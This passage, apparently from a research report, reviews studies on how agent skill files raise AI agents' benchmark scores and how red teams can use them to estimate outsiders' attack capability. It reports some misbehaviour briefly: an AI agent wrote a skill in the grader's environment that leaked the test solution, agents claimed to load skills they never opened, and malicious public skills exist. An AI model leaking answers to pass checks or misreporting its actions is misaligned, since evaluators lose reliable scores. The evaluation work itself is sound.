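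The worst skills tended to apply a fix for one task to every task. One skill for R programming originally had the agent create a summary file when the task required one. A later revision made the agent create one every time, and the practice score rose by 5 points while the held-out score fell by 5. Five points is only two tasks out of 40, so this example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence. An earlier revision to the same skill, which added general checks on files and row counts, raised the practice score by only 2.5 points but the held-out score by 10.

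An evaluator who looked only at practice scores would have preferred the harmful revision. Reading the revisions wouldn't have helped much either. Piao and colleagues had another model read them and predict their effect, and it judged both to be harmful. The model was better at ranking finished skills, agreeing with the held-out results on 108 of 126 pairs. But its predictions for single changes were weak on spreadsheet tasks and useless on the R tasks, so an evaluator has to run each change to find out whether it works. Piao and colleagues propose keeping a change only if it repairs more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. An evaluator looking for a ceiling could instead keep the new rule and write down when it applies.

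A large drop from practice to held-out tasks is one of METR's warning signs of overfitting, but the held-out tasks may also be harder. On the spreadsheet benchmark in Piao and colleagues' study, the agent's score fell by 17.5 to 30 points with skills and by 15 points without them, which leaves 2.5 to 15 points that overfitting could explain. It is therefore worth running the agent without skills on both sets.

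These results come from one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewriting skills automatically, and a careful human writer may overfit less. Automatic rewriting can also work. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) built a library of skills from 87 smartphone tasks and tested it on 30 others. The agent solved 22, while a baseline with no skills and three attempts per task solved 12. Half of the gain came from tasks where the agent found no suitable skill and wrote a new one. On the 16 tasks where it reused a skill from the library, it solved 12 and the baseline solved 7. This is encouraging, but 16 tasks is a small sample.

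### The line between know-how and answers

An overfitted skill is too narrow to help with other tasks, while a leaking skill gives away the solution to a test task. The river-gauge task from the first section, in which the agent has to find the stations that flooded, shows how a skill can gradually go from overfitted to leaking.

| What the skill contains | In the river task | Use on other rivers |
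|---|---|---|
| General method | Compare each day's highest reading with the flood stage and count the days at or above it | Full |
| Named data source | The package that supplies the readings and the table that lists flood stages | Full, within the United States |
| Reusable commands | Code that downloads readings for any list of stations and trims the table's extra column | Full, until an agency changes its format |
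| This task's commands | The same code with this task's stations, dates and output file filled in | None without rewriting |
| Expected output | The finished list of flooded stations, with the number of days for each | None |

The line between know-how and answers falls between the two rows of commands. Code that the agent can copy exactly is still know-how if the agent has to fill in the details of the task. An evaluator can test a doubtful skill by making a copy of the task with different details, such as other rivers and dates. If the agent does far better on the original than on the copy, and the two are about equally hard without the skill, the skill probably contains answers.

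The skill writer can still learn from the details of a failed practice run. Under a checklist in *SkillRevise*, the writer may use the task's instructions, its files, the agent's transcript and the test's error messages while revising, but the finished skill can't keep file names, fixed values, copied solution steps or guesses about hidden tests. For example, the writer has to replace a path such as "the March readings folder" with an instruction to find out where the task keeps its readings.

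*SkillRevise* reports a manual check of a sample of its own skills against this list, which found no direct leaks. The paper acknowledges that such a check can't rule out every leak, and that test feedback can still push a skill towards whatever the test happens to measure.

### How SkillsBench guards against leakage

Li and colleagues needed a rule against leakage because a skill containing answers would make their benchmark meaningless. Skills have to supply expertise for a class of problems, and contributors are supposed to take them from public sources or their own earlier experience instead of writing them for the test. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to work out which ones apply.

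An AI agent searches the skills in each submitted task for leaks. It rejects skills that contain task-specific file names, paths, identifiers or numbers, commands copied from the reference solution, expected outputs, or references to particular tests. A human reviewer then spends at least half an hour on each submission that passes the automated checks. Of 400 submissions, 87 were accepted into the benchmark, though many were rejected for reasons unrelated to leakage. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adopts the same rule against leaks and also hides reference solutions, correct values and grading code from the agent being tested.

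An evaluator should avoid naming the skill because the name can give away the method. Someone who reads "use the flood-detection skill" already knows that the task is about comparing readings with a threshold. The evaluator can still tell the agent to read the skills, as long as the instruction is the same for every task in the class and doesn't single out the right skill.

These checks are better at catching copied text than at catching a skill whose author knew what the test would look for. SkillsBench contributors submit the task, its skills and its tests together, and reviewers reject tasks that skills don't make noticeably easier. When Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks that gained most from skills, some of the skills specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the test checks. They recommend both as good writing practice, which is reasonable if the requirement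 exists outside the test. For example, a program that reads molecular structures needs its input in a certain format. If only the test requires the format, the skill is teaching the agent to pass the test.

The clearest leak in their study came from an AI agent that wrote its own skills. For a task about stopping a web page's layout from jumping around, the agent wrote the skill inside the environment that the grader would later check. The skill listed the faulty components by name, every page element the test would inspect, and the order in which to fix them. Claude Code passed every time with this skill and never with the human-written one. The instructions had forbidden the agent to solve the task, but it had everything it needed to describe the solution. Skill writers, human or AI, should not have access to the environments of the held-out tasks.

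Answers can also reach the agent without going through a skill. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) tested how well agents recover from errors when they call other software, and found that some error messages contained the correct value. Fixing this didn't change the results as expected, and the task prompts turned out to contain the success criteria word for word. A script now searches for both kinds of leak and stops the build if it finds one. An evaluator could run a similar search over the prompts, error messages and skill files.

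A model may also have seen a task's solution during training. METR recommends looking for specific evidence of this, such as long word-for-word quotations or a high score despite confused reasoning, before excluding the task. A high score alone isn't enough, because if it were, a developer could discard whichever tasks its model did best on.

### The flood-gauge criticism

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) think the SkillsBench safeguards failed. They describe its skills as "hand-crafted to overfit to each evaluation task". In their main example, the river-gauge task, they argue that the three skills together almost spell out the solution.

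By the standard in the table above, none of the three files contains an answer, since each would work just as well on another state's rivers. But Liu and colleagues have a point about the combination. Choosing those three skills from hundreds of thousands is most of the work of planning the solution, and an agent that receives exactly those three doesn't have to do it.

The disagreement is mostly about how wide the class of tasks is. If the class is "find the stations that flooded", the three skills cover all of it and are ordinary know-how. If the class is "analyse data about rivers", they cover only a small part of it, and a test drawn only from that part would greatly exaggerate how much they help. An evaluator can avoid this disagreement by defining the class before writing any skills and drawing the held-out tasks from all of it. A narrow skill then raises the score only on the few tasks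 it fits.

Liu and colleagues also removed the SkillsBench skills and had agents search about 34,000 public skills instead, and most of the benefit disappeared. An amateur who depended on that collection would therefore get much less out of the agent than the SkillsBench scores suggest, though the scores remain a fair estimate for an expert who could write such skills. The drop doesn't show that the original skills contained answers, because the public collection may have had nothing good on river gauges.

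### What leakage does to the score

Suppose an agent with good skills would pass a share *f* of all the tasks in a class, but the skills contain solutions to a share *λ* of the held-out tasks. If the agent always copies a solution when it has one, its expected score is *f + λ(1 − f)*. If *f* is 30% and *λ* is 25%, the evaluator would record about 48%. The outsider will attack a target whose solution nobody has written out, so 30% is the better estimate of how often the agent would succeed.

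Overstating a dangerous ability can do harm, even though it errs on the side of caution, because a developer who believes the inflated score may restrict a useful model for no reason. Leaked answers also hide differences between models, since a weak model can copy an answer about as well as a strong one.

Writing the practice answers into the skills can even make the final score too low. The agent stops failing the practice tasks, so the evaluator finds no major failures left and ends the loop early. The agent then attempts the held-out tasks with underdeveloped skills.

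### When a very specific skill is fair

The SkillsBench rules suit a benchmark that measures reusable expertise. An evaluator estimating what an outsider could do needs to ask instead whether the outsider would have the information before the attack. Real attackers often know a great deal about their target. If a company runs an old version of a program and someone has published working attack code for that version, a skill containing the code is fair, however narrow it is. SkillsBench would probably reject the skill for containing task-specific commands.

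The evaluator should leave published solutions to the test tasks out of the skills, even though anyone can download them. Hacking tasks often come from competitions whose participants later post their solutions online. Those solutions exist because the targets were exercises, and there are none for the network of a hospital or a bank. The evaluator should also leave out the expected output and anything taken from the grading code.

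Specific information is also fair if the agent can work it out from the task. In Piao and colleagues' method, the model writes a new skill for each task from the task's own files, tools and documentation, without seeing the correct answer or the grading code. The resulting skills are full of exact names and settings. The method had the highest held-out score on all six benchmarks, although it could retry each task once and the others couldn't. Liu and colleagues similarly let an agent attempt a task and then write skills for it without access to the tests. An outsider with the same model could use either method, so an evaluator can too.

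The skill writer may learn from failed attempts at the target only what the outsider could learn from them. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they like and read every error message, so an evaluator can fairly use the same messages to revise the skills until the outsider's budget runs out. Someone attacking a live network might get one attempt and learn only that it failed, so the evaluator should finish the skills before the agent first interacts with the target.

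## Which skills help most, and who should write them

A skill that doesn't give away the answers can still be weak. To put an upper bound on what outsiders could do, an evaluator has to know what a good skill contains and whether an expert or a model should write it.

SkillsBench offers the most evidence on which skills help most and who should write them. Its latest version has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity, and an automated test marks each run as a pass or a fail. By the benchmark's estimates, a specialist working without AI would need more than an hour for 81 of the tasks and more than four hours for 28 of them. Li and colleagues ran each task with and without its skills in 18 combinations of model and harness, three times each, for 9,396 runs. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them.

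Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The table shows eight of the 18, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
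| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code and OpenHands. With skills, it did eight points better in Claude Code than in OpenHands. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between harnesses grew from two points without skills to eight with them. An evaluator who compares harnesses before writing the skills could therefore conclude that the choice hardly matters and pick the worse harness.

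The average gain is probably larger than a typical skill would give on a typical task, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their quality rubric and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This selection suits an evaluator who wants the best case. But Li and colleagues didn't test agents given the same amount of unhelpful text, so they can't say how much of the gain comes from the know-how itself.

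*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a noticeably lower score on the 87 tasks with the same skills, also using GPT-5.5 in Codex. The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 54.0%, while Li and colleagues' rose from 46.8% to 66.5%. The two teams may have used different settings or versions of the tasks. The lower score is more surprising because Cheng and colleagues explicitly told their agents to consult the skills. The 12-point gap between the teams is a reason not to treat one team's best score as the highest score possible with those skills.

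The cybersecurity result matters most for safety testing, but it is one of the weakest. The pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4% over only seven tasks, and Li and colleagues caution against drawing inferences from so few. An intrusion-detection task rose from 0% to 81.5%, and an audit of software dependencies rose from 1.9% to 61.1%. If both belong to the cybersecurity group, as their subjects suggest, they account for the group's entire gain. Judging by their names, several of the tasks are also defensive, such as repairing a vulnerable server program, so they are weak evidence of how much skills would help an attacker.

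### What strong skills had in common

On the ten tasks that gained most, skills raised the pass rate by an average of 67 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on these tasks and found five features among the skills:

- a working script with sensible default settings, instead of a description of the method
- the name of the right data source and a warning about its quirks
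- the exact file format that the result must have
- a property that any correct answer must satisfy
- a short description specific enough for the agent to pick the skill immediately

One of the ten tasks is to work out from hedge funds' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission what the funds bought and sold. No combination passed it without skills, because agents either failed to find the right filings or misread the tables. The skill describes how to query the Commission's database, how the filings are laid out, and how to compare quarters. With the skill, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

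Another task, outside the top ten, asks for a pivot table in an Excel file. Without the skill, Codex loaded the data correctly but rearranged it by hand, so the file contained no real pivot table. The skill explains how to create one with a Python package, and it raised the average pass rate from 1.9% to 40.7%. In both cases the agent could already reason about the problem but lacked a few facts about a database or a piece of software.

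Most public skills don't include a script. Of the 767,430 skill folders that Li and colleagues downloaded, 59.9% contain only an instruction file. An evaluator may therefore be able to improve a good public skill with little effort by adding a tested script.

Looking only at the ten biggest successes is a poor way to find out what makes skills work, because weaker skills may have the same features. Cheng and colleagues used a better design for 23 of the tasks. They gave agents several rival skills for the same task and compared what the agents did with each. A model proposed patterns, two of the researchers checked them against the transcripts, and the result was a list of 17 practices for skill writers. Several concern what happens when work goes wrong:

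- State which tasks the skill does not suit.
- Have the agent check the finished file, and check it again after any later change.
- Say when to stop retrying and switch to another method.
- Keep the standard for success fixed while repairing a failure, unless there is evidence that the standard is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues haven't tested the practices one at a time, so these remain reasonable hypotheses. They fit the evidence below on why some skills do harm.

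### Why more skills and longer ones can help less

Li and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many skills came with them and by the total length of the instructions.

| Group | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
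| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
| Next quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Longer than half, up to the longest 5% | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

They conclude that short, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones, which give the agent more to read and can contain conflicting advice. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different tasks, and a job that needs six skills may be hard in ways that no skill can fix. The two halves of the table also overlap, because tasks with many skills tend to have more text. The 0.7-point figure for the longest documents comes from five tasks and amounts to about two extra passes in 270 runs.

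Li and colleagues' set-up may also have penalised long documents. They report a limit of 8,000 tokens on the text kept in view, and their harness drops the oldest turns once a run exceeds it. A long skill could therefore push the task's instructions out of view or be dropped itself. Long skills might do less harm in a harness that keeps more text. An evaluator can test this by running full and shortened versions of the same skill on the same practice tasks.

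Cheng and colleagues offer a more useful explanation for the weaker results with many skills. In the 41 tasks that come with at least three skills, they changed only the advice on how to combine the skills. One group of agents received a general request to use the skills. Another received a plan listing each step, the skill to use for it, and the files to pass to the next step.

| Combination | No skills | Skills, no plan | Skills and a plan |
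|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.7% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 35.0% | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 11.4% | 21.1% | 27.6% |

On the 11 tasks with five or six skills, the plan added between 21 and 27 points. In one task, the agent has to put the dates and totals from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all three runs without the plan and passed all three with it. The plan had the agent save the text it read from each receipt before extracting the figures. In one run, the agent compared its figures with the saved text, extracted them again and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

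An evaluator whose skills need to work together should therefore write a plan for using them together. But Cheng and colleagues wrote each plan by hand for one task, and such a plan is fair only if the outsider could have written it too.

An agent with too many skills installed may also overlook the useful one. A survey cited in *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can get worse at choosing from an unsorted library once it holds tens to hundreds of skills. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (2026) also examines selection errors in growing libraries. The effect isn't inevitable at the lower end of that range. In Chalef and colleagues' own tests, agents choosing from 31 to 62 skills opened at least one in 93% or more of the runs and still improved. The evaluator can avoid the problem by installing only the skills written for the class of tasks being tested.

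### Why some tasks got worse

On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents did worse with skills than without them. Li and colleagues give three explanations. Some skills call for a thorough but slow procedure when a simple one would do. Some draw the agent away from a method it already uses well. Others rely on specialised software that the agent can't repair when it breaks.

The measured losses are small. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, is a difference of four runs. Chance alone could produce that, so Li and colleagues' averages can't establish that skills hurt performance on any particular task.

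Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence for one of the 13, a task to schedule exams. Its skills put integer programming first. This technique finds the best schedule by solving a system of equations and constraints, but the task also accepts simpler search methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them, once after a long attempt to debug its integer program. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills in the same harness. When its solver stopped working in one run, it switched to a simpler method and submitted a valid schedule.

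Across nine combinations of model and harness, Cheng and colleagues found 32 tasks on which the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. With three runs per condition, some of these splits must be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that skills tuned for one model will work for another.

A harmful skill is easy to handle in a ceiling test because only the best-scoring set of skills counts. The evaluator should include a run with no skills among the sets and give every demanding method in a skill a simpler fallback. The evaluator should choose between sets using validation tasks, not the held-out ones.

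### Skills that a model writes in advance

Experts need time to write skills, so evaluators will want to know whether a model can write them instead. Li and colleagues tested the lowest-effort way to do this. One session of the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, using Anthropic's published skill for writing skills. It was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

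| Combination | No skills | Model's own skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. The transcripts don't show that badly written skills caused the drop for all three combinations. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills, so the text of the skills can't explain failures in those runs. The test was largely measuring whether agents noticed the files. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up time that the agent needed for the task.

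In some runs the skills themselves were at fault. One task asks for the mass of an object in a 3D scan. The model wrote confidently in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and included a conversion, which made the answer a thousand times too small or too large. The human-written skill includes a warning against this conversion. Even this example is uncertain, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading.

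Model-written skills are still risky because a model that hasn't tried a task can write down only guesses, which the agent then treats as instructions. Skills that a model wrote for each task did better for Piao and colleagues, whose agent could retry each task once. An evaluator who uses model-written skills should confirm that the agent opens them and let the model test its assumptions before writing them down.

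### Skills drawn from successful runs

A model can also write skills from the record of a successful run. Chalef and colleagues tested a service for this that their employer, Zep, sells. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted every task at its highest reasoning setting. The service turned Opus's confirmed successes into skills, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without them.

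Agents did better with the skills in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The three benchmarks cover customer support at a bank, code that operates phone and web applications, and office administration under written rules. On the administration benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 48% to 50% of the time without skills and 57% to 58% with them. The teacher had passed 52.8% of the time.

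This result doesn't show that a weak model with good skills is more capable than a strong one. Claude Opus 5.5, the teacher, attempted each of the 625 tasks once, without skills, so it may have failed some that it would pass on a second attempt. The weaker model attempted each task three times with notes from the teacher's successes. Chalef and colleagues also give the teacher's single run as one reason for the result. A fairer comparison would give the teacher its own skills and the same number of attempts.

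Most of the gain was on tasks that the teacher had already solved. On the banking benchmark, the weaker models gained 17 points on tasks that the teacher passed in all four attempts and 0.6 points on tasks that it never passed. The banking skills also name hidden tools that an agent otherwise has to look up in the bank's documents. By the standards of the previous section, much of this is practice on the test tasks. It is a fair model of an outsider who has beaten a target once and wants to repeat the attack on identical ones, but a poor guide to how the agent would do against a new target.

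In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 read up to 50 earlier runs, wrote a skill from them in one pass, and then applied it to tasks that were not used to write it. The best of six ways of doing this raised the pass rate on a benchmark of business support tasks by 3.8 points, from a baseline of 48.9%. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work, the best gain was 1.6 points from a baseline of 26.6%. Agents did worse in some fields, and one of the six ways lowered results on hotel bookings by 4.4 points.

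These gains are much smaller than the ones Chalef and colleagues report. New tasks are probably part of the reason, but Kang and colleagues also had no stronger teacher and no second draft. On the support benchmark, skills written from a mixture of successes and failures beat skills from successes alone by 2.4 points. The mixture came from tasks that the agent passed in 3 to 7 of 10 attempts, so a team might start with practice runs on tasks of medium difficulty. Telling the model which runs had succeeded added another 3.1 points, although the instructions to the model also changed. Neither effect was clear on the other benchmark. A red team usually knows whether a practice run worked, so it loses nothing by including the outcome.

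Skills can carry over to new tasks when a model lacks a basic procedure. In another of Chalef and colleagues' tests, a small model called Qwen3-8B learned from its own successes in a text game about household chores and then played in rooms it hadn't seen. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% overall, and from 4% to 65% on tasks that involve heating an object. When the prompt already contained a worked example of the right kind of chore, the overall rate rose only from 74.6% to 82.8%. The agent doesn't always need a stronger teacher, which matters to a developer whose newest model is also its best.

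### Skills from public marketplaces

Outsiders can also use skills that other people have published. For the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with one skill, Cheng and colleagues removed the benchmark's skill and looked for replacements. They began with 124,425 entries from two public sites and kept 37,596 after removing duplicates, incomplete entries and rarely downloaded ones. A model then ranked the five most relevant for each task, and they ran the agent with each of the five.

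| Combination | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top-ranked public skill | Public skill chosen by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

The top-ranked public skill gave GPT-5.5 44% and DeepSeek 73% of the gain they got from the benchmark's own skill. An outsider who only downloads skills can therefore get a good part of the benefit on these tasks. Qwen gained almost nothing from any skill, and the top-ranked public one made it perform worse.

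Relevance wasn't a reliable guide to which skill would help most. There were 69 groups, one for each task under each combination, and in 16 of them a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one. For a task about cleaning up laboratory results, the top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter, which needs the unit of each number, and the task doesn't give units. The second-ranked skill covers standardising units, removing incomplete records and spotting values outside the normal range, which is most of what the task requires.

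The last column of the table shows the effect of checking for this. Cheng and colleagues had a model break each task into separate operations and judge how well each skill supported them. A skill's score is its average over the operations, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for no support and -1 for a conflict with the task's rules. A skill that fully supports six of ten operations, partly supports two, omits one and conflicts on one would score 0.6. Choosing the skill with the highest score raised the pass rate by 4.3 to 5.8 points over the relevance ranking, or three to four extra passes in 69 runs. The method was developed on the same tasks, so it needs a test on others.

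A red team can run all five candidates on practice tasks and keep the best instead of relying on either ranking. This takes more runs but protects against a bad first choice.

### What a red team should include

A red team should use expert drafts, automated refinement and the best public skills, unless the outsider is an amateur who can only download skills. None of these studies measured an expert's draft that a model then refined, so the reason to combine the two is that experts and models have different weaknesses. An expert knows facts that a model would have to guess, such as which units a file uses, but may leave out steps that seem obvious. An agent that attempts the practice tasks will run into those gaps. When a model then rewrites the skill, it may turn a rule for one case into a rule for all cases, and the expert can catch that mistake.

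The expert should start with one to three short skills, each with a tested script, the exact names and formats the work depends on, and a simpler fallback method. The strongest model available should attempt the practice tasks, and another session should propose changes based on its successes and failures. If the tasks need several skills, the team should also write a general plan for combining them.

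The team should test public skills even when the expert's drafts seem better, because it can't know in advance which ones an outsider will find useful. Public skills can also give the expert ideas. The team should run the expert's skills, the refined skills and each public candidate as separate sets. Testing an additional set can't lower the best measured score in the long run, but putting every skill in one folder can make the agent worse. The team should also read public skills and run them in an isolated environment, since a study cited by Chalef and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

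## Running the test and calculating the score

Once the red team has several finished skill sets and a batch of held-out tasks, it runs the agent and uses a few hundred passes and failures to estimate what outsiders could achieve.

### The conditions to run

The red team should run each skill set under three conditions:

- no skills installed
- skills installed, with the agent deciding whether to open them
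- skills installed, with an instruction to read all of them before starting (force-loading)

The ceiling estimate is the highest score from the three conditions, and the other two conditions help explain it. If the agent does much worse when it decides for itself whether to load the skills than when they are force-loaded, their descriptions probably don't make clear when to use them. If the agent scores lower with force-loaded skills than with none, the skills are hurting its performance, as they did on some SkillsBench tasks.

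Each condition needs at least two harnesses, because one harness can get much more out of the same skills than another. A sensible pair is the model developer's own harness and one that works with many models. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger design, with two models in each of four harnesses and a fresh copy of the files for every run, but has no results yet. Two of its eight combinations put one company's model in another company's harness, which requires an outside service to translate between them.

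Their study covers ordinary use, so each model runs at its developer's default reasoning effort, which is medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and low for GPT-6.1 Sol. A ceiling test should use the highest effort the outsider could pay for. It also needs generous time and step limits, since reading and following a skill takes time and steps. On the office-administration benchmark that Chalef and colleagues used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hit the step limit in 9 to 17 runs with skills and in 5 to 8 without them.

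The red team should also finish running every condition before it loses access to the model. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex before their last experiment and had to switch to GPT-5.4, so they couldn't compare that experiment's scores with the earlier ones.

### How much the conditions matter

Liu and colleagues compared six conditions on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task. They tested three models, each in one harness. The table shows the pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen-Code.

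| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's skills, force-loaded | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Benchmark's skills, agent chooses | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Benchmark's skills plus distracting ones, agent chooses | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches 34,000 public skills, with the benchmark's included | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the public skills only | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

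The distracting skills looked relevant because they came from a search for each task. In the search conditions, the agent wrote its own queries and kept the five skills that seemed most useful. Claude's best search method put about two-thirds of the benchmark's skills among its top five.

Much of the decline came from agents leaving skills unopened. When Claude could choose, it opened at least one skill in 62% of runs and all of the benchmark's skills in 49%. With distracting skills present, it opened all of the benchmark's skills in 31%. When it had to search a collection without those skills, it opened at least one skill in 16%.

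Each condition had only 252 runs, so two conditions could easily differ by four points by chance. Claude's gain from force-loading was 4.2 points, or about 11 runs, and could be luck. Qwen's gain of 9.6 points is harder to explain by chance.

Force-loading made almost no difference for the third model, Kimi K2.5 in a harness called Terminus-2. Kimi passed 38.5% of runs with the skills force-loaded and 38.9% when it chose for itself, a difference of one run. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' description of force-loading as an upper bound on how much the benchmark's skills can help. Kimi already opened skills in 86% of runs when it could choose, so an instruction to read them changed little. Force-loading only fixes the problem of unread skills, and an agent can read a good skill and still apply it badly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* likewise found that opening exactly the right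 skill was neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

Kimi may have opened skills at a high rate because of the model or because of the harness. Liu and colleagues credit the harness, but they ran each model in only one harness, so they can't separate the two effects.

### Which condition resembles an outsider

A motivated outsider is in much the same position as someone running the force-loaded condition. A person who has written or bought a skill for an attack knows that it is relevant. They can uninstall every other skill, paste the text into the prompt, or tell the agent to read it, and they have no reason to make the agent search for it. The bottom rows of the table show results for an agent without that help, which has to find a useful skill itself or work without one. Testing only those conditions would have understated by 17 to 20 points what a skilled outsider could get from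 Claude.

An amateur is somewhere in between, because they can browse a public collection, pick a promising skill and force-load it. Liu and colleagues didn't test that condition. Cheng and colleagues came closer when they tested public skills, since they told the agent to consult the skill they had chosen for it.

An outsider can also have the agent adapt the skills it retrieves. In Liu and colleagues' refinement method, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts the task, judges its work without seeing the tests, and writes a new set of skills. It then tries the task again with the new set. The researchers tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and comes with no skills.

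| Model | No skills | Skills the agent found | The same skills after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

On one task, about splitting a neural network across several processors, Claude had found two partly relevant skills but opened only one. During refinement, it combined them into one skill that included a technique neither had spelled out, and it then passed the task.

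Refinement gives the agent an extra practice attempt, so part of the gain may come from the added computing rather than better skills. This matters little for a ceiling, because an outsider can run the extra practice too. The more important limit is that refinement needs good starting material. On SkillsBench, it raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the benchmark's skills were in the collection, but left it at about 38% when they weren't. Even with those skills in the collection, refinement lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7%, so the red team still needs to run the unrefined skills as well.

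### Checking that the agent read the skills

An evaluator can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the agent opened the skills. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, kept the right skills installed for 82 SkillsBench tasks and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The share of the right skills that agents opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. When the same models only had to pick out the relevant skills, they still found 73.9% of them, so they could recognise the right skills but often didn't look for them while doing the task.

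In a smaller check on 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the right skills when no irrelevant ones were installed and 30.9% when 1,000 irrelevant ones were. The share of tasks it passed barely changed, from 64.9% to 62.2%. An evaluator looking only at the pass rate would have missed that the agent was no longer opening most of the right skills. The paper recommends reporting both the pass rate and how often agents open the skills, which is sensible for any ceiling test.

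Installing only the skills under test avoids most of this problem. Telling the agent to use its skills is less reliable. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, a prompt asked agents to consider the skills before starting. One agent said it would load three named skills, opened only one, and failed the task. The red team should therefore check each transcript to see which skills the agent opened. If the agent skipped any, the simplest fix is to paste their text into the prompt.

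An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a task needs several. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 60% chance of opening each of four skills, independently, will open all four only 13% of the time. Before their main experiment, they require 60 runs in a row in which the agent opens the right skill, which gives 95% confidence that it does so more than 95% of the time. A red team could apply the same rule to its force-loading instruction, and could shorten the test by stopping each run once the agent has opened the files.

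### Re-running the winner

A red team that tests several skill sets under three conditions in two harnesses will have a dozen or more scores, and the highest is probably inflated by luck. Suppose five combinations would each pass 40% of runs in the long run, and the red team runs each one 50 times. Each measured score will typically be about 7 points too high or too low, and the highest of the five will average about 48%, even though the true rate for each is 40%.

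To correct for this, the evaluator should choose the winner, run it again on fresh trials, and report only the new score, which will average 40%. Rerunning the same tasks removes the effect of lucky runs, but the winner may also have happened to suit those tasks, so the evaluator should choose it on the validation tasks and rerun it on the held-out ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this problem the winner's curse in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. When they tuned prompts for a set of exam questions, reporting the winning prompt's original score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. To correct for this, they divide the evaluation questions in two, weight the candidates by their scores on one part, measure them on the other, and average the results over many divisions. This makes good use of scarce tasks, but it suits a ceiling test badly. At their standard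 setting, a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one that scores 40%, so the result is close to an average of all the candidates, whereas an outsider would use only the best one.

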